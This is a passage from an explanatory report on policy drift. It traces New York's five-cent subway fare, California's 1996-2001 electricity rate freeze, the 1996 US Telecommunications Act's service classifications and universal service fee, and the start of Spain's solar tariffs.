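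The Interborough's elevated lease and other debts appear to have caused its failure more directly than inflation did. Receivers took over in August 1932, when the Depression had lowered prices and the nickel was worth 3.6 cents in 1913 money, more than in any year since 1917. The company's interest and rent, however, were mostly fixed in dollars. TIME noted that its subways, taken alone, were still earning money for shareholders. A higher fare in the 1920s might nevertheless have given the company enough money to survive.

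Cars are a weak explanation for the trouble in the 1920s. The Federal Electric Railways Commission thought that private cars still competed less with streetcars than walking did, though it considered unregulated minibuses more serious competition. The Interborough's subway revenue rose by 39 percent between 1920 and 1927, while revenue on its elevated lines fell by 3 percent. Car use grew quickly, however, and probably mattered more later.

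The city also became a competitor of the private companies. In *Transit Truths* (1924), the Brooklyn company complained that the city had still not built a link in lower Manhattan promised in 1913. Also in 1924, the two sides failed to agree on changes to the Dual Contracts that would have allowed further extensions. Partly as a result, Hylan's administration began planning a third network, the city-run Independent System, which opened in 1932 and eventually cost about $850 million. Carpenter reports that the private companies' income fell during the 1930s as the new system's income grew, although the Depression must account for some of the loss.

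The Independent System is also a good test of whether the 1913 contracts kept the fare at five cents, because the system was not bound by them. The law allowed the city to charge five cents on the new lines for three years, after which fares had to cover running costs and debt. The system never came close to supporting itself, but successive legislatures extended the deadline, and politicians kept the five-cent fare even though they were free to raise it.

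### Public purchase and the ten-cent fare

The market value of the two private companies' securities fell from $450 million in 1928 to $190 million in 1937. Purchase plans in 1930 and 1932 had valued the companies' property at more than $470 million, but the city could not offer its own bonds in exchange because of its debt limit. An amendment to the state constitution removed that obstacle in 1939 by exempting $315 million of borrowing from the limit.

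In another ruling, a federal appeals court held in 1939 that the Interborough's receiver could not simply abandon the elevated lease, because the lines also carried obligations to the city. This gave the city a strong position in negotiations with the investors, and it used the ruling to press for a sale, as Judge Swan described in *American Brake Shoe & Foundry Co. v. Interborough Rapid Transit Co* (1941). The city completed its purchase of the property of the Interborough and its elevated landlord on 12 June 1940, and took over the Brooklyn company's lines the same month.

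The city paid about $164 million for the Interborough side, mostly in its own securities, although the courts had valued the property at $97 million. The holders of the Interborough's $35 million of stock received about $1 million. Years of the five-cent fare had probably helped depress the companies' value, but the city did not pay the lowest price it could. According to Swan, the city wanted a quick settlement and made an offer to every class of investor, including those who would otherwise have received nothing.

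Public ownership removed the companies' contract rights, but the fare stayed at five cents for another eight years. Consumer prices rose by 71 percent between 1940 and 1948. The fare's real value reached its lowest point in 1947, according to *Transit Fare for the New York City Subway, 1904-2015 (inflation adjusted)*. In July 1948 the city doubled the fare to ten cents, which was worth 4.1 cents in 1913 money, so a ride still cost less in real terms than when the city and the companies signed the contracts.

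## California's electricity rate freeze, 1996 to 2001

California's fixed electricity prices became unworkable much faster than New York's five-cent fare, which lost its value over decades. The prices took effect in 1998 and earned the utilities a surplus until the spring of 2000, but by January 2001 the two largest utilities were insolvent.

In the mid-1990s Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas and Electric supplied electricity to about 70 percent of Californians, each as a monopoly in its own territory. The state's Public Utilities Commission set the retail prices that customers paid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversaw the wholesale prices that utilities paid to power producers.

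*Causes and Lessons of the California Electricity Crisis*, a Congressional Budget Office study by Farmer, Zimmerman and Cohen (2001), reports that California customers paid an average of 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1996, 75 percent more than customers in the ten other western states. The utilities had built costly nuclear plants, and state regulators had set generous prices for power from "qualifying facilities", a category of producer that Congress created in 1978. In 1995 the utilities paid those producers 12.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 4.2 cents for power from other sources. The western states had about 20 percent more generating capacity than they needed, so wholesale power was cheap, and industrial customers wanted to buy it directly.

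### The compromise in Assembly Bill 1890

If customers left for cheaper suppliers, the utilities could not recover at competitive prices what they had spent on plants or promised to pay under old contracts. Economists call these past commitments stranded costs. The Los Angeles Times article *Assembly OKs Bill to Deregulate Electricity* put the amount customers would still have to pay at $28.5 billion.

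The legislature responded in August 1996 by passing Assembly Bill 1890 (AB 1890), which let customers choose their electricity supplier starting in 1998. According to the California Public Utilities Commission, the bill froze retail rates at their 10 June 1996 level, with a 10 percent discount for households and small businesses. The freeze would end once a utility had recovered the stranded costs of its power stations, or on 31 March 2002 at the latest.

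The utilities had to sell at least half of their fossil-fuel plants in the state, and eventually sold them all. They kept their nuclear and hydroelectric plants and their old contracts. They had to buy the rest of their power on new short-term markets, mainly the Power Exchange, which held an auction for each hour of the following day. A separate body, the Independent System Operator, ran the transmission grid and bought extra power at short notice to balance supply and demand.

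Each party expected to gain. The utilities gave up plants and their monopoly over customers, but would recover their past investments. Industrial customers would gain access to cheap wholesale power, and independent producers would gain a market. Households received an immediate discount, and the California Legislature's *AB 1890* (1996) listed a total cut of at least 20 percent by April 2002 as an aim. The discount was worth less than it appeared because the state financed it with bonds that customers repaid through a surcharge.

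The California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (1996) records that the law passed 77 to 0 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate. Some consumer advocates objected, but mainly because they thought the frozen rates were too high. Consumer Watchdog's *What Is Wrong with California's 1996 Deregulation Plan* says the law froze rates about 50 percent above the national average.

The plan depended on wholesale prices staying below the frozen retail rate. Joskow (2001) writes in *California's Electricity Crisis* that nobody raised the possibility that they might rise above it. Before 2000, the state commission worried mainly that the utilities would prolong the freeze to keep collecting the surplus.

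### From a surplus of $37 to a loss of $335

After paying for transmission and local distribution, a utility had about $65 left from the frozen rate for each megawatt-hour (1,000 kilowatt-hours) it sold. It bought the power at the wholesale price and put the rest towards its stranded costs:

amount recovered = $65 − wholesale price

The Power Exchange's day-ahead price averaged $28 in 1999, according to projectfinance.law's *California At Sea*. The table compares that average with two later prices from Joskow.

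| Period | Wholesale price per megawatt-hour | Surplus or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 average | $28 | $37 surplus |
| Summer 2000 | about $120 | $55 loss |
| Mid-December 2000 | almost $400 | about $335 loss |

The loss on one megawatt-hour bought in mid-December 2000 cancelled the surplus from nine sold at 1999 prices. The freeze had begun as a floor that kept retail prices from falling with wholesale prices. In less than a year it had become a ceiling without any change to its text, an example of policy drift.

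The utilities lost the $335 only on power they bought from other producers, which was nearly half of their sales. They sold the output of their remaining plants into the same market and bought it back, so a higher price raised their revenue and costs equally on that power.

High wholesale prices also made the utilities' nuclear and hydroelectric plants more valuable. By September 2000 PG&E and Edison argued that these plants were worth more than their value in the companies' accounts, so no stranded costs remained and the freeze should end under the terms of AB 1890. The law required the state commission to agree that no stranded costs remained, and the commission refused.

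### Why the utilities were buying at the daily price

A company that has promised to sell at a fixed price can protect itself by also fixing the price of its future purchases. California's utilities did little of this. The state commission required them to buy through the Power Exchange and the grid operator, and until 1999 the exchange sold no long-term contracts.

Officials wanted enough trading in the new auctions to make them competitive, and feared that long-term contracts would let the utilities keep control over the producers that had bought their plants. They also expected most customers to switch suppliers, which would have reduced how much power the utilities had to buy, but only about 3 percent of customers, representing 12 percent of demand, switched. Harvard Magazine's *The California Meltdown* (2001) describes the result as one of the largest uncovered bets on falling prices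 in any market.

In early 1999 the utilities asked permission to sign longer contracts. The commission first refused, then allowed limited purchases up to six months ahead, and eased the limits in 2000. It kept the right to review the contract prices afterwards, so a utility that signed could not be sure of recovering the cost.

A utility that had locked in a price of $35 per megawatt-hour for 90 percent of its purchases, the top of the range that state forecasters still expected in March 2000, would have gained $30 on each of those megawatt-hours in mid-December and lost $335 on each of the rest, for an average loss of $6.50. This level of protection was realistic, because spot markets, where buyers pay the current price for immediate delivery, supplied only 10 to 20 percent of demand in the restructured markets of New England and the mid-Atlantic states, compared with about half in California.

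The commission may not deserve all the blame. Farmer and colleagues doubt that the utilities understood their risk, and cite accounts that the utilities did not at first want fixed-price contracts. Those contracts generally cost more than spot power, and the utilities were trying to recover their stranded costs quickly.

### What happened when San Diego's freeze ended

San Diego Gas and Electric was the first to recover its stranded costs, so its customers began paying market prices. Farmer and colleagues date the change to July 1999, while Joskow dates it to the start of 2000. Customers benefited from low wholesale prices until May 2000, but in June the market price was three times as high as in the previous summer.

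When retail prices doubled, San Diego's customers used between 2.2 and 7.6 percent less electricity, depending on the hour, according to research by James Bushnell and Erin Mansur cited by Farmer and colleagues. But the public was furious, and in September the legislature capped the generation part of the rate at $65 per megawatt-hour, close to what the other two utilities could charge.

The new cap allowed San Diego Gas and Electric to recover its losses from customers later. Joskow reports that this promise was enough for private lenders to finance the company's power purchases. PG&E and Edison had no such promise. Letting them recover their losses later would not have made power cheaper, and lenders might have lost confidence if much larger debts had built up at December prices, but it could have given the state more time.

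### Seven months to insolvency

PG&E and Edison lost money all summer. In October 2000 the state commission raised Edison's limit on short-term borrowing from $700 million to $2 billion but left its retail rates unchanged. Officials had hoped that wholesale prices would fall when the hot weather ended. Instead, prices soared in November and December. By the end of the year the utilities were losing about $50 million a day and had about $12 billion in uncollected power costs.

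Utilities paid for wholesale power about 60 days after buying it, so the worst bills had not yet come due. Some California officials suggested that the companies were exaggerating their difficulties. In the first week of January 2001 the commission approved a temporary surcharge of one cent per kilowatt-hour, or $10 per megawatt-hour, which was about 3 percent of the mid-December loss on each megawatt-hour.

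On 16 January Edison announced that it could not pay $596 million it owed, according to PBS. PG&E stopped paying for power too. Producers became unwilling to sell to either company, and on 17 and 18 January the grid operator ordered rolling blackouts, briefly cutting off one area after another. California had six days of blackouts in 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Crisis Still Generating Problems*. The March blackouts affected about 5 percent of the state's homes and businesses, for less than two hours.

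In January Governor Gray Davis ordered the state's Department of Water Resources to buy electricity on the utilities' behalf. The department had spent about $8 billion by the end of May. On 27 March the commission announced a retail increase of about 40 percent, which customers first saw on their bills in June. PG&E filed for bankruptcy on 6 April, claiming debts of $8.9 billion. Edison avoided bankruptcy through a financial rescue.

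### Scarcity, market power or the freeze

Several changes made electricity more expensive to produce in 2000. Natural gas prices rose sharply, and power stations in the Los Angeles area had to pay much more for permits to emit nitrogen oxides. By September the permits added $30 to $40 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from an ordinary gas-fired steam plant. Hot weather and economic growth raised average demand in June by 12.7 percent from a year earlier. Neighbouring states needed more of their own power and low rivers reduced their hydroelectric output, so California's average imports in August fell from 6,358 megawatts in 1999 to 1,578 in 2000.

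Generating capacity across the West hardly changed between 1995 and 1999. Joskow blames the earlier surplus and the long argument over restructuring, since investors would not build plants before they knew the new rules. Farmer and colleagues doubt that the uncertainty mattered much, because companies also stopped building in neighbouring states that kept the old system.

Scarcity also gave sellers more market power, the ability to raise prices by selling less. *The Trouble With Electricity Markets* (Borenstein, 2002) explains that electricity is very costly to store and that customers' demand hardly responds to changes in wholesale prices. For example, a company that can generate 1,000 megawatts at a cost of $50 per megawatt-hour earns $50,000 an hour above its costs when the market price is $100. If shutting down 100 megawatts raises the price to $120, the company earns $63,000 an hour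 above its costs from the remaining 900, without conspiring with anyone.

In *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002) estimated how much market power contributed to the rise in wholesale spending, which went from $2.04 billion in June to October 1999 to $8.98 billion in the same months of 2000. They used technical data on each power station to calculate its running cost, then worked out what the price would have been if every owner had sold power whenever the price exceeded that cost, and compared the result with actual prices. They attributed 59 percent of the increase to market power and 21 percent to higher production costs. The other 20 percent was extra profit that low-cost plants would have earned in a competitive market, where every seller receives the price of the most expensive plant needed.

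Their method counts every departure from the competitive price as market power, including some that may have come from confusion or badly designed auctions. But actual prices stayed close to their cost estimates for long periods, which suggests that the auctions did not always raise prices.

Joskow and Edward Kahn attributed about a third of the wholesale price between June and September 2000 to market power. Borenstein and colleagues attributed half of that summer's spending to it. If a third of the $120 summer price came from market power, a competitive price would have been about $80, and the utilities would still have lost money with $65 to cover it. If half did, the competitive price would have been about $60, and they would roughly have broken even. The comparison is rough because the two estimates cover slightly different months, but both imply that the 1999 surplus would have largely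 or entirely disappeared even without misconduct.

The evidence for the following winter is harder to interpret. Peak demand in December was 33,672 megawatts, 1.9 percent lower than a year earlier, according to the California ISO (2001). Yet between November and May, as much as 16,000 of the roughly 44,000 megawatts of grid-connected capacity was out of service, about twice the usual amount. Producers blamed the installation of pollution controls and breakdowns after a hard summer, while state officials suspected that some producers had shut plants to raise prices. FERC checked several plants, many by telephone, and found no evidence of this, but Congress's investigative agency criticised the quality of FERC's work.

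Traders also manipulated the market. FERC's litigation staff recommended that the energy company Enron forfeit its entire profits in the western states from 1997 to 2003, more than $1.6 billion (FERC, 2020). That sum covers seven years and a much larger region, so it does not measure how much manipulation raised California's prices.

The freeze made the shortage worse, though it did not cause the initial rise in wholesale prices. Most customers had no reason to save power as it became scarce, and the grid operator ordered rolling blackouts when reserves fell below about 1.5 percent of demand. San Diego's response to higher prices suggests that ending the freeze could have prevented some of the blackouts. The freeze also made the utilities insolvent, which gave producers a reason to withhold power or charge more for the risk of not being paid.

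### Who could have acted, and how long they took

The utilities wanted the freeze to end, so nobody needed to negotiate with or compensate them. The state commission could have ended it by ruling that they had recovered their stranded costs, and the legislature could have ended it by amending AB 1890. FERC had no power over retail rates, but it could limit the wholesale prices the utilities paid. The table shows how long each response took, counting from mid-May 2000, when wholesale prices began to rise sharply.

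| Who acted | Action | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Grid operator, with FERC's approval | Cut its price cap from $750 to $500 in July and $250 in August | 2 to 3 months |
| Legislature | Capped San Diego's rates in September | 4 months |
| FERC | Found wholesale prices "unjust and unreasonable" on 15 November | 6 months |
| State commission | Approved a one-cent surcharge in early January | Almost 8 months |
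| State commission | Announced a 40 percent increase on 27 March | 10 months |
| FERC | Extended price limits to all hours and the whole western market on 18 June | 13 months |

The legislature acted fairly quickly, but it restored a fixed price rather than removing one. Politicians had seen in San Diego how voters reacted to market prices, which probably made the state commission less willing to raise rates elsewhere.

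The commission also reasonably objected to passing the cost on to customers. If market power accounted for a third or half of the wholesale price, a higher retail rate would have made customers pay for it. California officials therefore wanted FERC to bring down wholesale prices first. FERC replied that California could raise retail rates, allow long-term contracts and speed up permits for new plants. Each regulator controlled only one of the two prices that determined the utilities' losses, and each waited for the other to act. Edison asked a federal court to make FERC set reasonable wholesale rates, but the court refused on 5 January 2001, according to the California Senate Office of Research's *Energy Related Litigation in California*.

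FERC's first major attempt to control prices also failed. In December it replaced the $250 cap with a $150 limit that sellers could exceed if they justified their costs. A producer could evade the limit by selling to a trader, who could then cite the purchase price as a cost, and wholesale prices rose to about $400.

Joskow argues that the crisis would have been much smaller if state and federal regulators had acted in September 2000. It is not unusual for a regulator to take ten months to change a price, but at late December's rate of loss, each month of delay cost the utilities about $1.5 billion. An annual review would have been too slow. The commission had the power to act at any time, but this did not help while it was unwilling to do so.

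The state was buying in a panic when it began signing long-term contracts in early 2001. It committed to pay about $50 billion, mostly over ten years, though some contracts lasted up to 20. In June, spot prices fell back to their mid-May 2000 levels, well below the contract prices. Milder weather, cheaper gas, conservation, the return of idle plants and FERC's new limits all helped. California had ended the retail freeze, but its customers and taxpayers now had to pay for new long-term commitments.

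## The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 and its fixed service categories

Congress passed the Telecommunications Act in February 1996, six months before California's legislature froze electricity rates. The Act was another attempt to open monopolies to competition. The part that became the most outdated was a pair of definitions that sorted communications services into two categories with very different rules. Almost nobody had broadband at home when Congress wrote them, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, later changed its position repeatedly on which category broadband belonged in.

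### Opening local networks in return for long distance

In 1984 the settlement of a federal antitrust case broke up AT&T, which had supplied most American telephone service. Seven regional Bell companies took over its local networks, and each was close to a monopoly in its region. The settlement kept them out of the long-distance market because a company that controlled local lines could obstruct long-distance rivals that needed those lines to reach their customers.

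Under the 1996 Act, the Bell companies had to connect competitors' networks to their own, lease parts of their networks at prices based on cost, and sell their services wholesale to companies that wanted to resell them. A Bell company could then apply to the FCC, one state at a time, for permission to sell long distance to its local customers. Section 271 of the amended law listed 14 requirements for approval and prohibited the FCC from narrowing or extending them.

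The company had to perform its side of the bargain first, so the government could withhold the reward until satisfied. The FCC rejected five applications before approving Bell Atlantic's for New York in December 1999. It granted the last approval, for Arizona, in December 2003.

The government had less leverage over a Bell company after granting it permission to sell long-distance service. The Bell companies fought the leasing rules in court for years, and after several defeats the FCC withdrew some of the most important ones. By then, mobile plans that included long-distance calls were making separate long-distance service obsolete. In 2005 SBC, one of the Bell companies, bought AT&T. The permission had lost much of its value within a decade, but the Bell companies had already opened their networks to earn it. The most durable competition came from cable and mobile companies, which had their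 own networks.

### Two categories for one internet connection

Congress defined telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, without changing the information's form or content. A company that offers this to the public for a fee provides a "telecommunications service" and is a common carrier, so it must serve everyone on reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination. An "information service" offers customers the ability to acquire, store, process or retrieve information through telecommunications, and the FCC has much less power over it.

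The Act's distinction between telecommunications services and information services grew out of FCC rules from 1980, which exempted companies that processed data over telephone lines from telephone regulation. The distinction still suited the internet of 1996. A household rented a line from the telephone company and used it to dial an internet provider such as America Online. The telephone company sold a telecommunications service, and America Online sold an information service.

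A broadband company combines telecommunications and information services. It carries data between the customer and the rest of the internet, which resembles telecommunications, but it also supplies functions such as email and the directory that converts website names into numerical addresses. The Act's definitions do not make clear whether the customer is buying one product or two.

A service's classification had large consequences because Congress had created no category between telecommunications services and information services. Law Dork's *Sixth Circuit strikes down net neutrality rule* explains that a telecommunications service is easier to regulate as a common carrier. Classification also affects which agency is in charge, since the Federal Trade Commission, the general consumer protection agency, has no authority over common-carrier services.

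### Brand X and the reversals that followed

In March 2002 the FCC ruled that cable broadband was purely an information service. Brand X, a small internet provider in California that wanted access to the cable companies' lines, challenged the ruling and won in a federal appeals court. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2005 by six votes to three.

Courts at the time followed a rule from the 1984 case *Chevron*. If a statute was unclear and the agency responsible for it had adopted a reasonable reading, judges had to accept that reading even if they preferred another. In *Brand X*, Justice Clarence Thomas found the word "offer" unclear. He reasoned that a car dealer offers cars but does not separately offer the engine. Justice Antonin Scalia replied in dissent that a pizzeria that brings pizzas to people's homes does offer delivery.

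The majority decided only that the FCC's choice was reasonable, which left the commission free to choose differently later if it gave good reasons. Congress had never expressly given the FCC power to move a service from one category to the other, but *Chevron* in effect let the commission update how services were classified.

The FCC used this freedom in a dispute over net neutrality, the principle that broadband companies should not block, slow or favour particular internet traffic. It adopted voluntary guidelines in 2005 and tried to enforce them against a provider in 2008, according to Mondaq's *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down*. The provider, Comcast, had interfered with customers' file-sharing. An appeals court ruled in 2010 that the FCC had not shown it had the authority to act against Comcast. The FCC then wrote formal rules, and in 2014 the same court struck down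 the most important ones because they imposed common-carrier duties on companies the FCC had said were not common carriers.

That left reclassification as the main way to impose such rules. A Democratic majority on the commission moved broadband into the telecommunications category in 2015, a Republican majority moved it back in 2017, and another Democratic majority reversed that decision in April 2024.

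| FCC decision | Category chosen | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Information service (cable broadband) | Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2016 |
| 2017 | Information service | D.C. Circuit upheld most of it in 2019 |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service | Sixth Circuit struck it down in 2025 |

Broadband became faster between 2015 and 2024, but it did not become a different kind of service each time the FCC reclassified it. The later reversals followed elections more closely than technology, so they are poor examples of drift. Flexible interpretation allowed the FCC to adapt an old statute, but it also allowed each new majority to undo the previous one's decisions.

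### Loper Bright and the best reading of an old statute

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Herring-fishing companies did not want to pay for the observers the government required on their boats, and the statute did not specify who should pay. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a 1946 law on agency procedure requires judges to decide legal questions for themselves. He argued that even an unclear statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it. Judges may find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has held it ever since.

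On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this approach to broadband. It held that the FCC must treat both fixed and mobile broadband as lightly regulated services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025). Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* reports that the judges first considered whether *Brand X* bound them. They then interpreted the statute themselves. Judge Richard Griffin reasoned that a broadband connection gives customers the capability to retrieve information, even if other companies created and stored it. Law Dork quotes him as writing that the court could now "end the FCC's vacillations".

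*Loper Bright* makes an old definition harder to adapt because the agency can no longer choose between plausible readings. Under *Chevron*, if a new service fit neither category well, the FCC could put it in the category whose rules would work better and move it later if the choice turned out badly. A court now has to decide which category's 1996 definition fits the service best, regardless of whether common-carrier rules would be useful for it. An agency that updates its reading also becomes less persuasive to judges, who give more weight to consistent interpretations.

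The Sixth Circuit's ruling binds the FCC unless the Supreme Court overturns it or Congress amends the definitions, which Congress has not done since 1996. The commission has little reason to seek either change. NRTC's *Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals Strikes Down FCC’s Title II Order* notes that the incoming chairman, Brendan Carr, had opposed both the 2015 and 2024 orders.

Congress can still avoid this problem by writing a law that expressly lets an agency define a term or fill in a standard. Roberts accepted that Congress may do this, and judges then check that the agency has stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. *Loper Bright* therefore matters most for definitions without a revision clause, including any in federal AI statutes.

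People who disagree about broadband regulation also disagree about whether the Sixth Circuit's ruling locked in a mistake. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC's "Net Neutrality" Order* (2025), described common-carrier regulation of broadband as heavy-handed and the information category as a light-touch regime that Congress had enacted. On that view, the statute was working as Congress intended and needed no repair. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025) that it had supported the FCC because it expected the rules to restrict what broadband companies did with personal data, including selling customers' locations.

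### How the universal service charge rose

The drift is easier to measure in the fee that pays for universal service, the policy of making communications available and affordable across the country. When AT&T was a monopoly, regulators kept some services cheap partly by letting it charge more for others. Congress replaced these hidden subsidies with explicit payments in 1996, as Judge Edith Brown Clement explains in *Consumers’ Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026). The universal service fund now spends about $8 billion a year on rural networks and on discounts for poor households, schools, libraries and rural health care providers.

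Under a system that the FCC adopted in 1997, telecommunications companies pay a percentage of what they earn from their customers. The assessable revenue is mainly from interstate and international telephone service, and most companies pass the charge on in their bills. The FCC recalculates the percentage every quarter:

contribution rate = money the fund needs ÷ assessable revenue

The FCC's *Proposed Second Quarter 2002 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2002) started with revenue of $19.219 billion and subtracted 1 percent for bills that companies would not pay. Dividing the $1.385 billion the fund needed by the remaining $19.027 billion gave a rate of 7.28 percent.

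The FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026) also adjusts for the surcharge that companies collect from customers, which now counts as part of their revenue. To avoid charging a fee on the fee, the FCC subtracted the $2.003 billion the fund needed from revenue of $7.222 billion, then took off the 1 percent. This left $5.167 billion, and the rate was 38.8 percent.

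The extra step makes the two published rates hard to compare, so the table calculates both quarters both ways.

| | Second quarter 2002 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money needed | $1.385 billion | $2.003 billion |
| Revenue before deductions | $19.219 billion | $7.222 billion |
| Rate by the 2002 method | 7.3% | 28.0% |
| Rate by the 2026 method | 7.8% | 38.8% |

Calculated by the 2002 method, the rate almost quadrupled, because the money needed rose by 45 percent while the revenue to which the rate applied fell by 62 percent. If that revenue had stayed at its 2002 level, the larger fund would have needed a rate of 10.5 percent. Consumer prices rose by more than 80 percent over the same period, so the fund was collecting less in real terms even as the rate reached a record.

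Revenue had been a little higher still in the second half of 1999, at $42.3 billion, or about $21.2 billion a quarter, according to *Federal Universal Service Support Mechanisms Fund Size Projections and Contribution Base* (2000), a filing by USAC, the nonprofit company that runs the fund. The FCC used that revenue to set the rate for the last quarter of 2000, which was 5.67 percent according to SkySwitch's *FCC USF Contribution Factor*. For the last quarter of 2026, USAC projected revenue of $6.9 billion in its *Federal Universal Service Support Mechanisms Quarterly Contribution Base* (2026), and the rate was 42 percent. Neenan reported in *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* (2026) that the rate will rise to 48.3 percent in that quarter. A customer with $10 of interstate telephone charges can then expect to pay up to $4.83 more.

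Americans were spending more on communications than ever, but the money was going to broadband and mobile data, which do not count towards assessable revenue. A high rate probably speeds up the decline in that revenue, because it gives customers another reason to drop telephone service and gives companies that sell calls and data together an incentive to attribute as much of the price as they can to data.

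New York's fixed fare left the subway short of revenue as costs rose. The universal service rate, by contrast, adjusts every quarter, so the programmes kept receiving money. But the formula changes only the percentage, not which revenue it applies to, so each adjustment put a heavier charge on the telephone revenue that remained.

### Why the FCC did not charge broadband

The FCC did repair parts of the system. Mobile companies often could not tell which calls crossed state lines, so the commission let them assume that a fixed share of their revenue was interstate. In 2002 it raised the share from 15 to 28.5 percent because the old figure no longer reflected market conditions, according to the Federal Register (2002). In 2006 it raised the share again, to 37.1 percent. That year it also began charging companies that provided telephone calls over the internet, using its express power under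 the Act to require contributions from other providers of interstate telecommunications when the public interest demanded it.

The FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015 and again in 2024, but both times it exempted broadband revenue from the fund's contribution base. The old definitions therefore don't explain the whole problem. A new fee on broadband bills would have been unpopular, and it would have raised the price of a service that the fund was trying to make affordable.

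The FCC acknowledged in 2001 that it might need to revisit the contribution system, and it asked again for ideas on reform in *Universal Service Contribution Methodology; a National Broadband Plan for Our Future* (2012). Charging broadband became legally harder in January 2025, when the Sixth Circuit ruled out the simplest way to do it. The commission would now have to rely on its power over other providers of telecommunications, which would invite a new lawsuit, or wait for Congress.

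The advocacy group Consumers' Research challenged the charge in court, arguing that Congress had unconstitutionally handed its taxing power to the FCC, which had in turn handed it to a private company. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. The majority found that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance and limits, even though the statute contains no maximum rate or dollar amount. It also found the company's role lawful because the FCC kept the final decision, as Legal 500's *If At First You Don’t Succeed* (2026) explains.

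The opposite ruling would have endangered many other statutes that let agencies set amounts within broad principles. The decision protected Congress's ability to write an adjustable charge, but it did nothing about the shrinking base.

In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled on narrower grounds that the FCC had created the company without the specific authorisation from Congress that a 1945 law on government corporations requires. The court cancelled the 38.1 percent rate for the last quarter of 2025, and Consumers' Research has challenged every quarterly rate since, according to the National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*. On 30 November the FCC asked all 17 of the court's judges to rehear the case, warning that the ruling could immediately disrupt the fund, as Neenan reported in *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit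 Ruling Against USF Administrator* (2026).

### Forbearance and the Act's other revision clauses

The 1996 Act had a stronger revision clause than most regulatory statutes. Section 10 requires the FCC to forbear from applying a rule, or even a provision of the statute, to a telecommunications company or service if three conditions hold. The rule or provision must not be needed to keep prices and practices reasonable and non-discriminatory, it must not be needed to protect consumers, and dropping it must be in the public interest.

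Companies can petition the FCC for forbearance, and a petition succeeds automatically if the FCC does not deny it within a year, or 15 months with an extension. In March 2006 the four sitting commissioners split evenly over Verizon's request for relief from common-carrier rules on some broadband services for businesses. The deadline passed and Verizon got the relief. An appeals court later held that competitors could not challenge the outcome because the FCC had made no decision to review.

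A veto point usually keeps existing rules in place. California's frozen electricity rates, for example, survived because the state's commission would not act. Section 10 has the opposite effect, because a rule lapses if the federal commission does not act. Congress protected the central bargain, however, by prohibiting forbearance from the network-opening duties and the long-distance checklist until companies had fully implemented them.

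Forbearance also let the FCC create the intermediate category that Congress had left out. When it moved broadband into the telecommunications category in 2015, it declined to apply more than 700 rules, including those on setting prices in advance and leasing lines to competitors. It kept the general duties it needed for net neutrality. This did not reassure broadband companies, partly because a later commission could withdraw the exemptions.

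Forbearance under section 10 lets the FCC remove duties from a telecommunications service, but not add duties to an information service. When the commission could classify broadband as a telecommunications service, it could start with more rules than it wanted and remove most of them. The Sixth Circuit's decision ruled out that classification, so forbearance no longer helps with broadband.

Another revision clause let the purpose of the universal service fund change. Congress defined universal service as "an evolving level" of service, which the FCC must set periodically, taking account of advances in technology, so the fund could begin paying for rural broadband without a new statute. Congress had made the fund's spending rules easier to update than its revenue rules, and the fund came to support broadband with a charge on telephone calls.

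### The case for broad categories

The two definitions would probably have become outdated sooner if Congress had made them more specific. The legal definition of a telecommunications service does not depend on the equipment that carries it, so the category could cover copper wires, fibre, cable and radio without amendment. A definition based on the telephone networks of 1996 would have excluded some of these from the start.

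In another part of the Act, Congress told the FCC to encourage the spread of "advanced telecommunications capability", which it defined by what users could do, such as send and receive high-quality video. It left the FCC to choose the qualifying speed. The FCC set it at 200 kilobits per second in 1999, then raised it for downloads to 25 megabits per second in 2015 and 100 megabits per second in 2024, 500 times the original figure. If Congress had put the 1999 speed in the statute, it would have had to pass a new law for each increase or accept a standard that almost every connection met.

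The categories were also clear for most of what people do online. Search engines, online shops and video sites could start without asking the FCC for permission or filing their prices, because they were not offering pure transmission. Many supporters of net neutrality wanted to keep that freedom and proposed regulating only the connection. But the connection was hard to classify, and because every other service needed it, that one question led to two decades of litigation.

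It is difficult to show that the uncertainty did much economic damage. Companies built broadband networks under both classifications, and no large provider failed because of either one. Each side produced investment figures that favoured its position, but these are weak evidence because the 2015 classification was in force for only three years, companies could expect a future commission to reverse it, and investment also depends on demand and on where a company is in its upgrade cycle.

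Internet providers did not start blocking websites widely after the repeal of the federal net neutrality rules in 2018, despite the fears of some of the rules' supporters. But California passed its own net neutrality law that year, and a federal appeals court let it stand in 2022, partly because the FCC had given up the authority it would have needed to override the state. National companies may have found it easier to follow California's rules everywhere, so their behaviour after the repeal is a poor guide to what they would have done without any rules.

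## Spain's guaranteed solar tariffs, 2007 to the arbitration awards

In May 2007 the Spanish government guaranteed small solar plants about 44 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 25 years. The total yearly subsidy grew more than thirteenfold in two years, and from 2010 the government cut payments to existing plants.

### What the decree promised

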